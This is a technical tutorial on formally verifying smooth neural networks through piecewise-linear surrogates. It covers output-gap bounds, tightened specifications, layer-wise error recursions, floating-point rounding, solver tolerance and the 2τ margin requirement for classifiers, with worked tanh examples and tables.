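# Tightening Verification Specifications to Absorb Surrogate Error

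## Why a proof about a surrogate needs a safety margin

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, aims to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, not just the inputs that were tested. The standard example is proving that an image classifier gives a photograph the same label however its pixels change, as long as each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Engineers want similar proofs about networks that prevent aircraft collisions or control machines.

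Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a scalar activation function. Some activation functions consist of straight pieces. The best known is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and has slope 1 for positive z. Others are smooth curves, such as the hyperbolic tangent tanh, the S-shaped sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero.

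The exact verification methods require a piecewise-linear network. To use them for a smooth original network, f, we can build a piecewise-linear surrogate, g, that computes nearly the same function, verify g, and apply the result to f. The two networks agree only approximately, so f may violate a condition that g meets. The solution is to prove a condition on g that is stricter by enough to cover the largest difference between the two networks.

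### Specifications, soundness and completeness

A specification pairs a set of inputs C with a condition P on the outputs, and the network f satisfies it if f(x) meets P for every x in C. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) express robustness in this form in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. C contains every input in which each coordinate is within ε of the corresponding coordinate of a given example, and P requires the correct class to have a higher score than every other class.

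Verifiers usually test a property's negation by looking for a counterexample, meaning an input in C whose output violates P. The property is true if none exists. In the field's annual competition, each specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

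*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. Many useful verifiers are sound but leave some queries unsettled. They replace each curve with a line above it and a line below it, then compute which outputs the lines allow. If all of those outputs satisfy P, the proof is valid. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown", because the lines may allow a violating output that the original curves do not.

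It doesn't take much slack for this to happen. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a tiny two-input sigmoid network, where the task is to prove that one output always exceeds the other. The property is true, but the proof can fail depending on which lines are used to approximate the sigmoid. One choice of lines puts the difference between the outputs between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves the property. Another choice, whose lines hug the sigmoid more closely, puts it between −0.079 and 6.073, which doesn't prove the property because the lower bound is negative.

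### What straight pieces buy

Bunel and colleagues call a network piecewise linear if C can be divided into polyhedra so that the network is a linear function on each. Checking a linear condition on a single polyhedron is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. There are finitely many polyhedra, so a verifier can in principle check them all and reach a definite answer.

Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each ranging over [−2, 2], hidden neurons a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and output y = −a − b. The task is to prove y > −5. Bounding each neuron separately fails because a and b can each reach 4, which guarantees only y ≥ −8. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ completes the proof. If the sum is non-negative, then b = 0 and y = −a ≥ −4. If it is negative, then a = 0 and y = −b ≥ −4.

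Alternating between bounding and splitting like this is branch-and-bound. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the same either/or choice to a general-purpose optimiser, by giving every ReLU a binary variable δ. Suppose the ReLU's input ẑ lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, and write z for its output. The encoding is four linear constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ)

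When δ = 0, the constraints force z = 0, and when δ = 1, they force z = ẑ, so together they reproduce the ReLU exactly. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) instead use one component to propose an on/off pattern for the ReLUs and another to check whether any input fits that pattern and violates the property. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early verifier of this kind, which only handles networks whose components are all piecewise linear.

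Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives a method that also covers hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which are piecewise linear approximations of tanh and sigmoid. The number of sets it has to track grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the method does terminate with an exact answer.

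With a smooth activation such as tanh, no finite number of splits turns the verification problem into a list of linear programs. A ReLU split at 0 is linear on each side, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, but tanh is still curved on both sides of any split. More splits shrink the gap between the curve and its bounding lines but never remove it.

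There is also a deeper obstacle. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification queries for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU (a logarithmic variant of ReLU) is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed in the 1950s: whether any algorithm can decide all first-order statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, still get a positive answer only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about transcendental numbers. (One direction of the equivalence proof relies on NLReLU, so the result doesn't show that networks with tanh alone are this hard.)

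Those results concern exact answers. If an error of ε in the output is acceptable, the difference between smooth and piecewise-linear activations mostly disappears. Isac and colleagues point out that computing a network's output range to within ε is NP-complete for both. Practical tools make use of this. The method of Shi and colleagues runs branch-and-bound directly on smooth networks, fitting tighter linear bounds after each split. On one network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound sigmoid and GELU above and below with step functions. They prove that sufficiently fine steps give a definite answer about any rival class, unless the correct class's minimum margin over that rival is exactly zero.

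α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, can verify smooth networks with tanh and sigmoid activations without a surrogate. A surrogate is worth considering when the available verifier accepts only ReLUs (as does Bright, another entrant that Ladner and colleagues list), when g is much smaller than f, or when the activations are too unusual for the standard tools. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) covers Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every neuron learns its own curve. The paper replaces each curve with a piecewise-linear function plus a bounded error. It also proves that any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so the piecewise-linear part is an ordinary ReLU network.

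### A one-neuron example

A simple example has one input x and two classes. Let f give the first class the score tanh(x) and the second class the score −tanh(x). The classification margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is 2tanh(x) when the first class is correct. Let the nominal input be x = 1. The first class scores higher for every positive x, the scores tie at x = 0, and the second class scores higher below 0. The true radius is therefore 1, because any change to the input smaller than 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged.

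For the surrogate, mark the points of the tanh curve at the integers and join neighbouring points with straight lines. Call the resulting function p, so that g has scores p(x) and −p(x). Since tanh(0) = 0, tanh(1) ≈ 0.7616 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.9640, on the interval [0, 2] this comes to

p(x) = 0.7616·ReLU(x) − 0.5592·ReLU(x − 1)

which is a two-neuron ReLU network.

How far apart can tanh and p be? A classical formula answers this for any twice-differentiable function ψ. On an interval from a to b, let p be the straight line through the two end points of the curve. Then for each x in the interval there is some point ξ, also in the interval, with

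ψ(x) − p(x) = ½ ψ''(ξ)(x − a)(x − b)

The product (x − a)(x − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4 for an interval of width h. Hence

|ψ(x) − p(x)| ≤ (h²/8) · max|ψ''|

For tanh the second derivative is −2tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)). Its size peaks where tanh(x) = 1/√3, at 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.7698. With h = 1 the formula gives 0.7698/8 ≈ 0.0962. Both scores of f pass the activation through with weight 1 or −1, so this number also bounds the difference between each output of f and the same output of g. It is the output-gap bound, τ = 0.0962. (In a deep network, errors from early neurons pass through later layers, and finding a valid τ takes more work.)

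The bound is a little pessimistic. The largest actual gap on [0, 1] is about 0.082, near x = 0.53, and on [1, 2] it is only about 0.043. The formula overestimates the gap because it combines the sharpest bend anywhere on the curve with the worst position inside an interval, and these need not coincide. Halving the spacing h divides the bound by four, so points at every half-integer would give τ ≈ 0.0241, with twice as many straight pieces.

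Suppose the specification makes no allowance for the difference between g and f, and requires that the first score never exceed 0.5 for inputs in [0, 0.6]. On that interval p rises from 0 to 0.457, so a sound and complete verifier will correctly prove that g meets the specification. But f, the network in use, violates it, because tanh(0.6) ≈ 0.537.

The same thing can happen to the predicted class. With corners at the integers, p and tanh happen to have the same sign everywhere, because one corner is at 0. With corners at …, −0.75, 0.25, 1.25, …, the surrogate crosses zero at about −0.028. One can then prove that the first class wins on g for every input from −0.02 to 2, even though f assigns the second class to every input from −0.02 up to 0.

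### The transfer argument

The repair has three steps.

1. Bound the gap. Prove a number τ such that, for every input in C, no output of f differs from the same output of g by more than τ.
2. Strengthen the property by the bound. Replace P with a condition P′ strict enough that whenever an output vector satisfies P′, every vector within τ of it in each coordinate satisfies P.
3. Prove the stronger property on g, for every input in C.

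For any x in C, g(x) satisfies P′ by step 3, and f(x) lies within τ of g(x) by step 1, so f(x) satisfies P by step 2. This holds regardless of how g was built or which verifier carried out step 3, provided the verifier is sound.

Subtracting the safety margin of 0.0962 tightens the condition "the first score never exceeds 0.5" to "the first score never exceeds 0.4038". Three input intervals illustrate the effect of tightening.

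| Inputs | Largest first score of g | Tightened condition on g (at most 0.4038) | Largest first score of f | Original condition on f (at most 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.50] | 0.381 | holds | 0.462 | true, and proved |
| [0, 0.54] | 0.411 | fails | 0.493 | true, but not proved |
| [0, 0.60] | 0.457 | fails | 0.537 | false |

The margin blocks the false claim about [0, 0.60], but it also prevents a proof in the middle row, where f does meet the condition. The method is therefore incomplete for f even when the verifier is complete for g. A failure on g is inconclusive because the surrogate alone cannot distinguish the last two rows.

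Li and colleagues state a version of the argument for classifiers, using a pruned network (one with redundant parameters removed) as the surrogate instead of a piecewise-linear copy of a smooth network. Their theorem requires the surrogate's margin to exceed 2τ, because the correct class's score can be τ lower in the original network while a rival's is τ higher. The theorem also proves that the original is not robust if the pruned network's worst-case margin is −2τ or lower.

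In the competition's file format, a specification describes a counterexample, so making the property stricter means loosening that description. Ladner and colleagues warn about such loosening in another setting. Earlier competitions allowed small constraint violations to account for rounding, which could give a solution to a query that had none, so two contradictory answers might both count as correct. In the transfer argument, the loosening is deliberate. If nothing fits the looser description on g, nothing fits the original description on f, but a solution on g need not be a counterexample for f.

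Schwartz and colleagues allow for surrogate error by attaching a bounded error variable to every neuron, instead of making a single correction at the output. The solver then handles all these variables together. MILP and SMT tools can take such variables without modification, but bound-propagation tools need code changes. Tightening the specification changes only the condition to be proved, so the verifier can stay the same.

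## What the output-gap bound must guarantee

The transfer argument takes τ as an input and works with any value that bounds the difference between f and g. If τ is too small, the later steps won't detect the mistake, because they don't use f.

### Conditions on τ

τ must be a proven upper bound on the gap between the two networks' outputs. Running both networks on many inputs and taking the largest difference gives only a lower bound, because the gap may be larger at an untested input. In the one-neuron example, where p joins the points of the tanh curve at the integers with straight lines, the outputs match exactly at 0, 1 and 2 but differ by up to 0.082 between them.

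Samples can support a proof if we also know how fast the gap can change between them. On [0, 2], the slope of tanh(x) − p(x) is at most 0.35 in absolute value. The largest gap on a grid with spacing 0.1 is 0.0813, and no point in the interval is more than 0.05 from a grid point, so the true gap is at most 0.0813 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.099. This takes 21 samples for one input variable, but the same grid on ten variables would take 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion.

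The bound must also hold everywhere in the region the verifier queries. The two-neuron network for p approximates tanh only on [0, 2]. At x = 3 it outputs 1.166, while tanh is 0.995. At x = −0.5 it outputs 0, while tanh is −0.462, a gap almost five times the bound of 0.0962. Li and colleagues, who use pruned networks as surrogates, require τ to hold at every point of the perturbation region. A search for the largest certified radius queries a series of regions, so it needs either one τ that holds on the largest region or a new τ for each.

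The same problem can occur unnoticed in the inner layers of a deep network. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum that it passes to its activation function, and the surrogate's straight pieces must cover every pre-activation that the region can produce. Interval arithmetic gives a safe range. Its upper end is calculated from the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and its lower end from the reverse. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5 and both inputs in [0, 1] has a pre-activation between −0.5 and 2.5, which goes outside the range where p is accurate. Li and colleagues' convergence theorem explicitly assumes this kind of coverage.

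Finally, the guarantee must specify the norm in which τ is measured. The transfer argument so far uses the maximum norm, in which τ limits the difference in each output separately. Some methods instead produce a Euclidean bound, which limits the length of the whole difference vector. A Euclidean bound is also valid as a maximum-norm bound, since no coordinate of a vector is larger than its length. Converting a maximum-norm bound to a Euclidean one multiplies it by √n for n outputs, which is about 3.2 for ten classes.

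### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose that g has the same weights as f and differs only in its activation functions. Write a_l for the outputs of layer l in f and c_l for those in g:

a_l = σ(W_l a_(l−1) + b_l)

c_l = p_l(W_l c_(l−1) + b_l)

Let e_l be the largest difference between corresponding coordinates of a_l and c_l over all inputs in the region. To bound e_l, we introduce the intermediate value σ(W_l c_(l−1) + b_l), which the smooth activation would produce from the surrogate's inputs. This splits the difference between a_l and c_l into two parts.

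- From a_l to the intermediate value, the activation function is the same and only its input changes. Each weighted sum changes by at most ‖W_l‖·e_(l−1), where ‖W_l‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W_l. The activation multiplies this by at most its steepest slope s, which is 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU.
- From the intermediate value to c_l, the input is the same and only the activation function changes. The difference is at most δ_l, the largest gap between σ and p_l over the surrogate's range of pre-activations.

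With α_l = s·‖W_l‖, this gives

e_l ≤ δ_l + α_l·e_(l−1)

Both networks receive the same input, so e_0 = 0. Substituting each line into the next gives, for three layers,

e_3 ≤ δ_3 + α_3·δ_2 + α_3·α_2·δ_1

and in general the new error of each layer multiplied by the α of every later layer. The value at the last layer is a valid τ. (An intermediate value p_l(W_l a_(l−1) + b_l) works too, but then δ_l must cover the pre-activations of f, and s must be the steepest slope of p_l.)

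Suppose a network has two hidden layers of tanh neurons and a linear output layer. The surrogate connects points on the tanh curve with straight lines at every multiple of 0.5, so δ = 0.0241 in both hidden layers. The largest row sums are 4 in the second layer and 3 in the output layer.

| Layer | New error δ | Factor α | Error bound e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tanh) | 0.0241 | no earlier error | 0.0241 |
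| 2 (tanh) | 0.0241 | 4 | 0.1205 |
| 3 (linear) | 0 | 3 | 0.3615 |

The result, τ = 0.3615, is 15 times the error of a single neuron. The first layer contributes 12 × 0.0241 = 0.2892, or 80%, because its error passes through both later weight matrices. If the row sums were 8 and 6, τ would be 1.30. Even a row sum of 10 is not unusual, since 50 incoming weights with an average size of 0.2 produce it. With τ = 0.3615, the condition "the first score never exceeds 0.5" becomes "the first score never exceeds 0.1385".

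The recursion is pessimistic because it assumes that the weighted errors never cancel. For positive inputs, the straight pieces lie below the tanh curve, so two neurons with positive inputs have errors of the same sign. If the next neuron weights these errors by 2 and −2, they partly cancel, and the combined error is at most 0.0482. The recursion uses the absolute row sum of 4 and gives a bound of 0.0964. Methods that track the difference between the network and its surrogate through the layers can use this cancellation to get sharper bounds.

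Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, proved a recursion of the same shape for a surrogate that merges neurons with similar incoming weights and biases. Merging keeps the activation functions, so the surrogate of a smooth network is also smooth. The new error in each layer comes from the mismatch between merged neurons and grows with the size of the values passing through. The amplification factor a is the number of neurons in a layer times the largest single weight, which is cruder than a row sum. If each layer adds new error b, the bound after k layers is b·(1 + 2a + … + (2a)^(k−1)). With 50 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and an activation slope of at most 1, a is 5, and six layers give 111,111 times b. A bound like that would rarely be useful in practice unless b were tiny, and Prabhakar reports no experiments.

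Li and colleagues' step functions lead to the same sum of products. Here the new error is the step width times the activation's steepest slope, and the whole sum is doubled to cover a classification margin.

Every norm in these formulas must be exact or an overestimate. Row sums are easy to compute, but the Euclidean version needs the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the familiar power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, approaches it from above, so it is safe to stop at any point.

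### Running both networks side by side

The recursion requires f and g to have matching layers. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use a more general construction that merges the two networks into one that outputs exactly f(x) − g(x). The first layer stacks the weights of f on top of those of g, so both receive the same input. In the following layers, zero off-diagonal blocks in each weight matrix keep the two computations separate. If g has fewer layers than f, extra layers with identity weights carry its values forward unchanged. The last layer subtracts g's output from f's.

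Finding the gap is now an ordinary verification task. A verifier computes the set of outputs that the merged network can reach from the region and takes the largest norm in that set. For ReLU networks, the reachable set is a union of polyhedra. A norm reaches its maximum over a polyhedron at a corner, so checking finitely many corners is enough.

A good bound on the merged network's output requires a method that tracks how both halves depend on the same x, for example by bounding each with linear functions of x. Plain interval arithmetic treats the halves as unrelated until the final subtraction. For tanh and p on [0, 2], each half ranges over [0, 0.964], so the computed difference ranges from −0.964 to 0.964, which gives a bound about twelve times the true gap.

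Xiang and Shao's first example shows how large the gap bound can be. They generated a random ReLU network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output, and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons to imitate it. They then computed the reachable set of the merged network with the verification tool NNV and obtained a gap bound of 26.1227. The original network's output is therefore certain to lie within 26.1227 of the surrogate's, in a band more than 52 wide.

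With a gap bound of 26.12, proving that the original never exceeds 100 requires proving that the surrogate never exceeds 73.88. That may be possible if the original's outputs stay far below 100, but then the property was never in much doubt. A property that the original meets by less than 26.12 might still be provable if the surrogate errs on the safe side, but nothing in the method makes that likely. To prove that one class score exceeds another when each has this gap bound, the surrogate's margin must exceed 52.24. Whether 26.12 is large depends on the scale of the outputs, so a gap bound should always be reported with the range of the outputs or, better, the slack in the property. The same construction gave bounds between 0.0013 and 0.1838 for 27 compressed aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

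A large bound can mean that the networks' outputs differ greatly or that the analysis is loose, and sampling can help tell which. If the largest sampled difference is close to τ, a sharper analysis cannot help much, and the surrogate needs to improve. Training on input-output data, as Xiang and Shao did, usually makes the average error small but does not control the worst case.

Both of their networks are piecewise linear. If f has smooth activations, so does half of the merged network, and the exact methods that motivated the surrogate don't apply to it. The difference then has to be bounded with a relaxation, such as a pair of lines around each activation curve, which gives an overestimate.

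The relaxation used to bound the merged network can also be applied directly to f, without a surrogate, and sometimes that is the better choice. The surrogate helps when the output gap is easier to bound than the property is to prove on f. For example, a loose relaxation of f may fail to prove a property by a wide margin, while the activation errors are small enough at every neuron that a crude bound on their total is sufficient. The exact verifier then handles the harder task of proving the tightened property on g. The same τ also applies to every property on the same region, so it can be computed once and reused across queries.

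### Rounding in the deployed network

So far f has been a function on the real numbers. The deployed network, f̂, runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. If ρ is a proved bound on the difference between f̂ and f over the whole region, then f̂ differs from g by at most τ + ρ, and the tightened specification must allow for that sum. The surrogate g is never deployed, so its rounding matters only inside the verifier.

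Murray found that rounding can defeat certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. The certifier bounds how fast a network's output can change and thus tends to understate robustness, but this slack was not always enough to absorb the rounding. On three ReLU image classifiers running in float32, the common 32-bit format, Murray found pairs of inputs that refute certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary images found no failures at the radii people normally use.

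That result changed when Murray altered the weights, adding a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier and cancelling it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 it leaves rounding errors proportional to the constant. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the float32 network classifies differently. In a similarly altered network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, there were 370 such cases. A τ computed in real arithmetic would not account for these errors either, since the constant cancels in both f and g.

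Murray's remedy has the same form as the recursion for τ:

D_l = α_l·D_(l−1) + β_l

D_l bounds the Euclidean distance between the exact and floating-point values at layer l, for every input within the perturbation radius. In float32, α_l is very nearly the spectral norm of the weights. The new error β_l is roughly the product of the number of inputs to the layer, the format's relative rounding error, and a bound on the size of the values being rounded. For 784 inputs, the product of the first two is about 0.00005 in float32 and 0.38 in float16. Murray's method certified nothing in float16. The method also checks that no value can overflow, because the error formulas are invalid if one does.

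The table below shows how subtracting the rounding bound from the margin affected six ReLU networks without a surrogate. The "measured" column uses a more precise run of each network to tighten the bound while preserving the proof.

| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, worst-case rounding bound | Certified, measured bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
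| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The networks for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten characters, have the same architecture, but the CIFAR-10 network lost 27 percentage points and the EMNIST-ByClass network only about 1. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the perturbation, a ratio of 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST-ByClass. The ratio matters because rounding error grows with the values, while the useful margin grows with the perturbation.

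The check subtracts a rounding bound twice because it starts from a floating-point margin measured at the original image and ends with a floating-point margin at another input. A proof about g covers the whole region in real arithmetic, so transferring it to f̂ requires switching between real and floating-point arithmetic only once.

The theory has a gap for smooth originals because Murray assumes that activation functions introduce no rounding of their own, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh or the sigmoid. Murray expects covering them to add one more term to the bound. If so, a single recursion could handle both kinds of error, with δ_l + β_l as the new error at each layer. Tanh has an advantage here because its outputs, unlike GELU's, are bounded. They never exceed 1 in magnitude, which limits the values that later layers round.

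Where the allowance for rounding enters also matters. GPUPoly, the verifier that *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes, turns every coefficient of its bounds into an interval and rounds the ends outward, which doubles its memory use. Murray compared this approach with a single allowance at the output on five image classifiers in float32, using a version of GPUPoly that somewhat undercounts rounding. On four of them, GPUPoly kept between 1.3% and 70% of the images that it could verify when ignoring rounding. Murray's method, with the measured bound, kept at least 76.6% on all five. Murray's explanation is that the single allowance grows only with the spectral norms, whereas GPUPoly's allowances apply to every product and compound through the width and depth of the network. This favours putting ρ into the specification, next to τ.

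Another option is to verify the floating-point program directly, which removes the need for ρ. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) specify and check networks this way in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. According to Murray, their benchmark goes up to 170,000 parameters, and existing program verifiers solve few of its instances.

### Solver tolerance

The verifier adds its own numerical error. Virtually all mixed-integer solvers compute in floating point and accept small violations of the constraints, as *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) explains. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, passes its hardest subproblems to the commercial solver Gurobi and calls this the standard choice for complete verification. Its soundness theorem assumes that the solver is sound.

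If η is a proved limit on the solver's error in bounding an output, the condition "the score never exceeds c" becomes "the score never exceeds c − τ − ρ − η" on the surrogate. This relies on the solver's lower and upper bounds rather than the best solution it has found. A solver that minimises the margin usually stops when its best solution is close to its proved lower bound, and the true minimum may lie anywhere between them.

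An η chosen by experience has the same weakness as a sampled τ, even though solver errors are usually tiny compared with τ. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that a complete verifier's robustness claims can fail on real implementations. In one of their searches, Jia and Rinard allowed 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the verifier's error as a practical setting for finding difficult inputs, but they warn that tuning parameters cannot make an unsound verifier sound.

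Several methods can now give a proved value. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) presents a method that certifies a linear program's answer to within a threshold set by the user, and that threshold could serve directly as η for each linear program. SCIP 10.0 has an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs that uses rational arithmetic with no tolerances and produces a certificate that can be checked independently.

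Checking a certificate can be much simpler than establishing that a solver can be trusted. To show that the constraints Ax ≤ b have no solution, it is enough to give non-negative multipliers λ for which λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, because weighting the constraints by λ and adding them gives the contradiction 0 < 0. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes checking these multipliers in rational arithmetic, so that a solver error cannot make a false proof pass. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a certified checker that does this for the neural network verifier Marabou.

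These tools are best suited to piecewise-linear surrogates. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026), a paper on an unrelated optimisation problem, lists Gurobi's tolerances as a weakness in its computer proofs. Those proofs could not use exact arithmetic because their constraints are quadratic, and no rational solver handles quadratic constraints. A ReLU surrogate with a linear specification needs only linear constraints and binary variables, and its floating-point weights are exact rational numbers, so an exact solver can handle the problem unchanged and η is zero.

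## Requiring a larger classification margin

For a classifier, the tightened specification requires the correct class's score on g to exceed every other class's score by more than 2τ. A lemma about margins shows that this is enough to absorb the surrogate error.

### How far the margin can move

Let c be the correct class, and write the classification margin of a score vector a as

m(a) = a_c − max a_j, with the maximum over all j ≠ c

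The lemma, from Li and colleagues, limits how much the margins of two score vectors a and b can differ:

|m(a) − m(b)| ≤ 2 · max |a_k − b_k|

To prove the lemma, suppose no score in a differs from the same score in b by more than τ. The correct class then scores at least b_c − τ in a. Each rival scores at most τ more in a than in b, so the best rival score in a is at most the best rival score in b plus τ, even if the two scores belong to different classes. Subtracting gives m(a) ≥ m(b) − 2τ, and exchanging a and b gives the other half of the lemma.

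This covers one input at a time, whereas robustness depends on the worst-case margin Φ, and the two networks may have their worst cases at different inputs. Let x_f be an input in the region where the margin of f is smallest. Then

Φ_f = m(f(x_f)) ≥ m(g(x_f)) − 2τ ≥ Φ_g − 2τ

The last step holds because Φ_g is the smallest margin of g anywhere in the region, including at x_f. Starting from the worst input for g gives Φ_g ≥ Φ_f − 2τ in the same way, so

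Φ_g − 2τ ≤ Φ_f ≤ Φ_g + 2τ

If Φ_g is greater than 2τ, then Φ_f is positive and f is robust on the region.

The tanh example shows that the factor of two is sometimes necessary. At x = 0.5, f has scores 0.462 and −0.462, and g has scores 0.381 and −0.381. Each score of g is off by 0.081, but in opposite directions, so the margins (0.924 and 0.762) differ by 0.162, twice the error in each score. The same happens at every x, including the one where the score error is largest, so the factor of two is needed even with the smallest valid τ.

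In this case g understates the margin, which is harmless. The surrogate with corners at −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25 overstates it near zero. At x = −0.02 this surrogate puts the first class ahead by 0.015, while f puts it behind by 0.040. The corners are still one unit apart, so τ = 0.0962 remains valid, and the tightened condition requires a lead of more than 2τ, or about 0.192. The surrogate's lead of 0.015 fails this condition, which prevents the false proof. No smaller multiple of τ is safe for every pair of networks, because if g has scores of τ and −τ at some input, the bound allows both scores of f to be 0, which is a tie.

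The factor disappears when a classifier compares a single output with a fixed threshold. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies ReLU networks of this kind with noise added to their weights, where the answer changes only if the output moves by its full distance from the threshold. Single-output classifiers are still no easier to certify. The tanh example could use the single score 2tanh(x) with a threshold of 0, but doubling the score also doubles its error.

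### Other norms

A Euclidean bound on the output gap limits the errors in all the scores jointly, so the margin requirement is smaller. The lead over a rival j is a_c − a_j. It changes by the dot product of the vector of score changes with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The latter has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·τ. This holds for every rival, so Φ_g > √2·τ is enough to certify f.

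The same factor appears in work on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input moves. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves the output vector by at most L·r. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) therefore requires a margin of √2·L·r at the original input. The same arithmetic applies in the transfer argument, where the network changes instead of the input. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) derives the constant for every p-norm. Applied to an output gap, its result gives a requirement of 2^(1−1/p)·τ, which is 2τ for the maximum norm, √2·τ for the Euclidean norm, and τ when τ limits the sum of the absolute errors. The paper also shows that its guarantee is the best possible if one knows only the network's Lipschitz constant.

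It's best to use the same norm as the gap analysis. Treating a Euclidean bound as a maximum-norm bound raises the required margin from 1.41τ to 2τ. Converting a maximum-norm bound to a Euclidean one raises it from 2τ to 4.47τ with ten classes, because the conversion multiplies the bound by √10. From here on, τ is a maximum-norm bound.

### Certified, refuted or inconclusive

Verifiers often bound Φ_g without computing it exactly. Li and colleagues' transfer theorem therefore takes a lower bound L_g and an upper bound U_g, and concludes that

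L_g − 2τ ≤ Φ_f ≤ U_g + 2τ

There are three possible verdicts:

- If L_g > 2τ, then f is robust on the region.
- If U_g ≤ −2τ, then f is not robust on the region.
- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Li and colleagues define robustness as a positive worst-case margin, so a tie counts as a failure. This is why the first inequality is strict and the second is not.

The table applies the theorem to the tanh example, where the first class is correct and 2τ ≈ 0.192. The surrogate now has corners at all the integers, so it also covers negative inputs. Both margins are smallest at the left end of each interval, which makes Φ_g easy to compute exactly.

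| Inputs | Φ_g | Verdict on f | Φ_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 1.8] | 0.305 | certified | 0.395 |
| [0.05, 1.95] | 0.076 | inconclusive | 0.100 |
| [−0.05, 2.05] | −0.076 | inconclusive | −0.100 |
| [−0.2, 2.2] | −0.305 | refuted | −0.395 |

In the third row, g misclassifies some inputs, and a verifier that is complete for g can prove it. But this doesn't refute robustness for f, since the surrogate's error could account for a deficit of 0.076.

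A verdict can be inconclusive because the bounds L_g and U_g are too far apart, in which case running the verifier longer may resolve it. It can also be inconclusive because Φ_g itself lies between −2τ and 2τ, and then even computing Φ_g exactly would not resolve it.

For their pruned surrogates, Li and colleagues compute τ with a layer-by-layer recursion like the one for activation errors. The new error in each layer is the largest row sum of the removed weights' absolute values, times a bound on the values those weights would have multiplied. Their experiments test other parts of the framework and don't measure how often each verdict occurs in practice.

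An ordinary adversarial search on g is enough for refutation, without a complete verifier, because the margin of g at any input in the region is an upper bound on Φ_g and can serve as U_g. If the search finds an input where the margin of g is −2τ or lower, then by the lemma the margin of f at that input is zero or negative.

### Counterexamples from the surrogate

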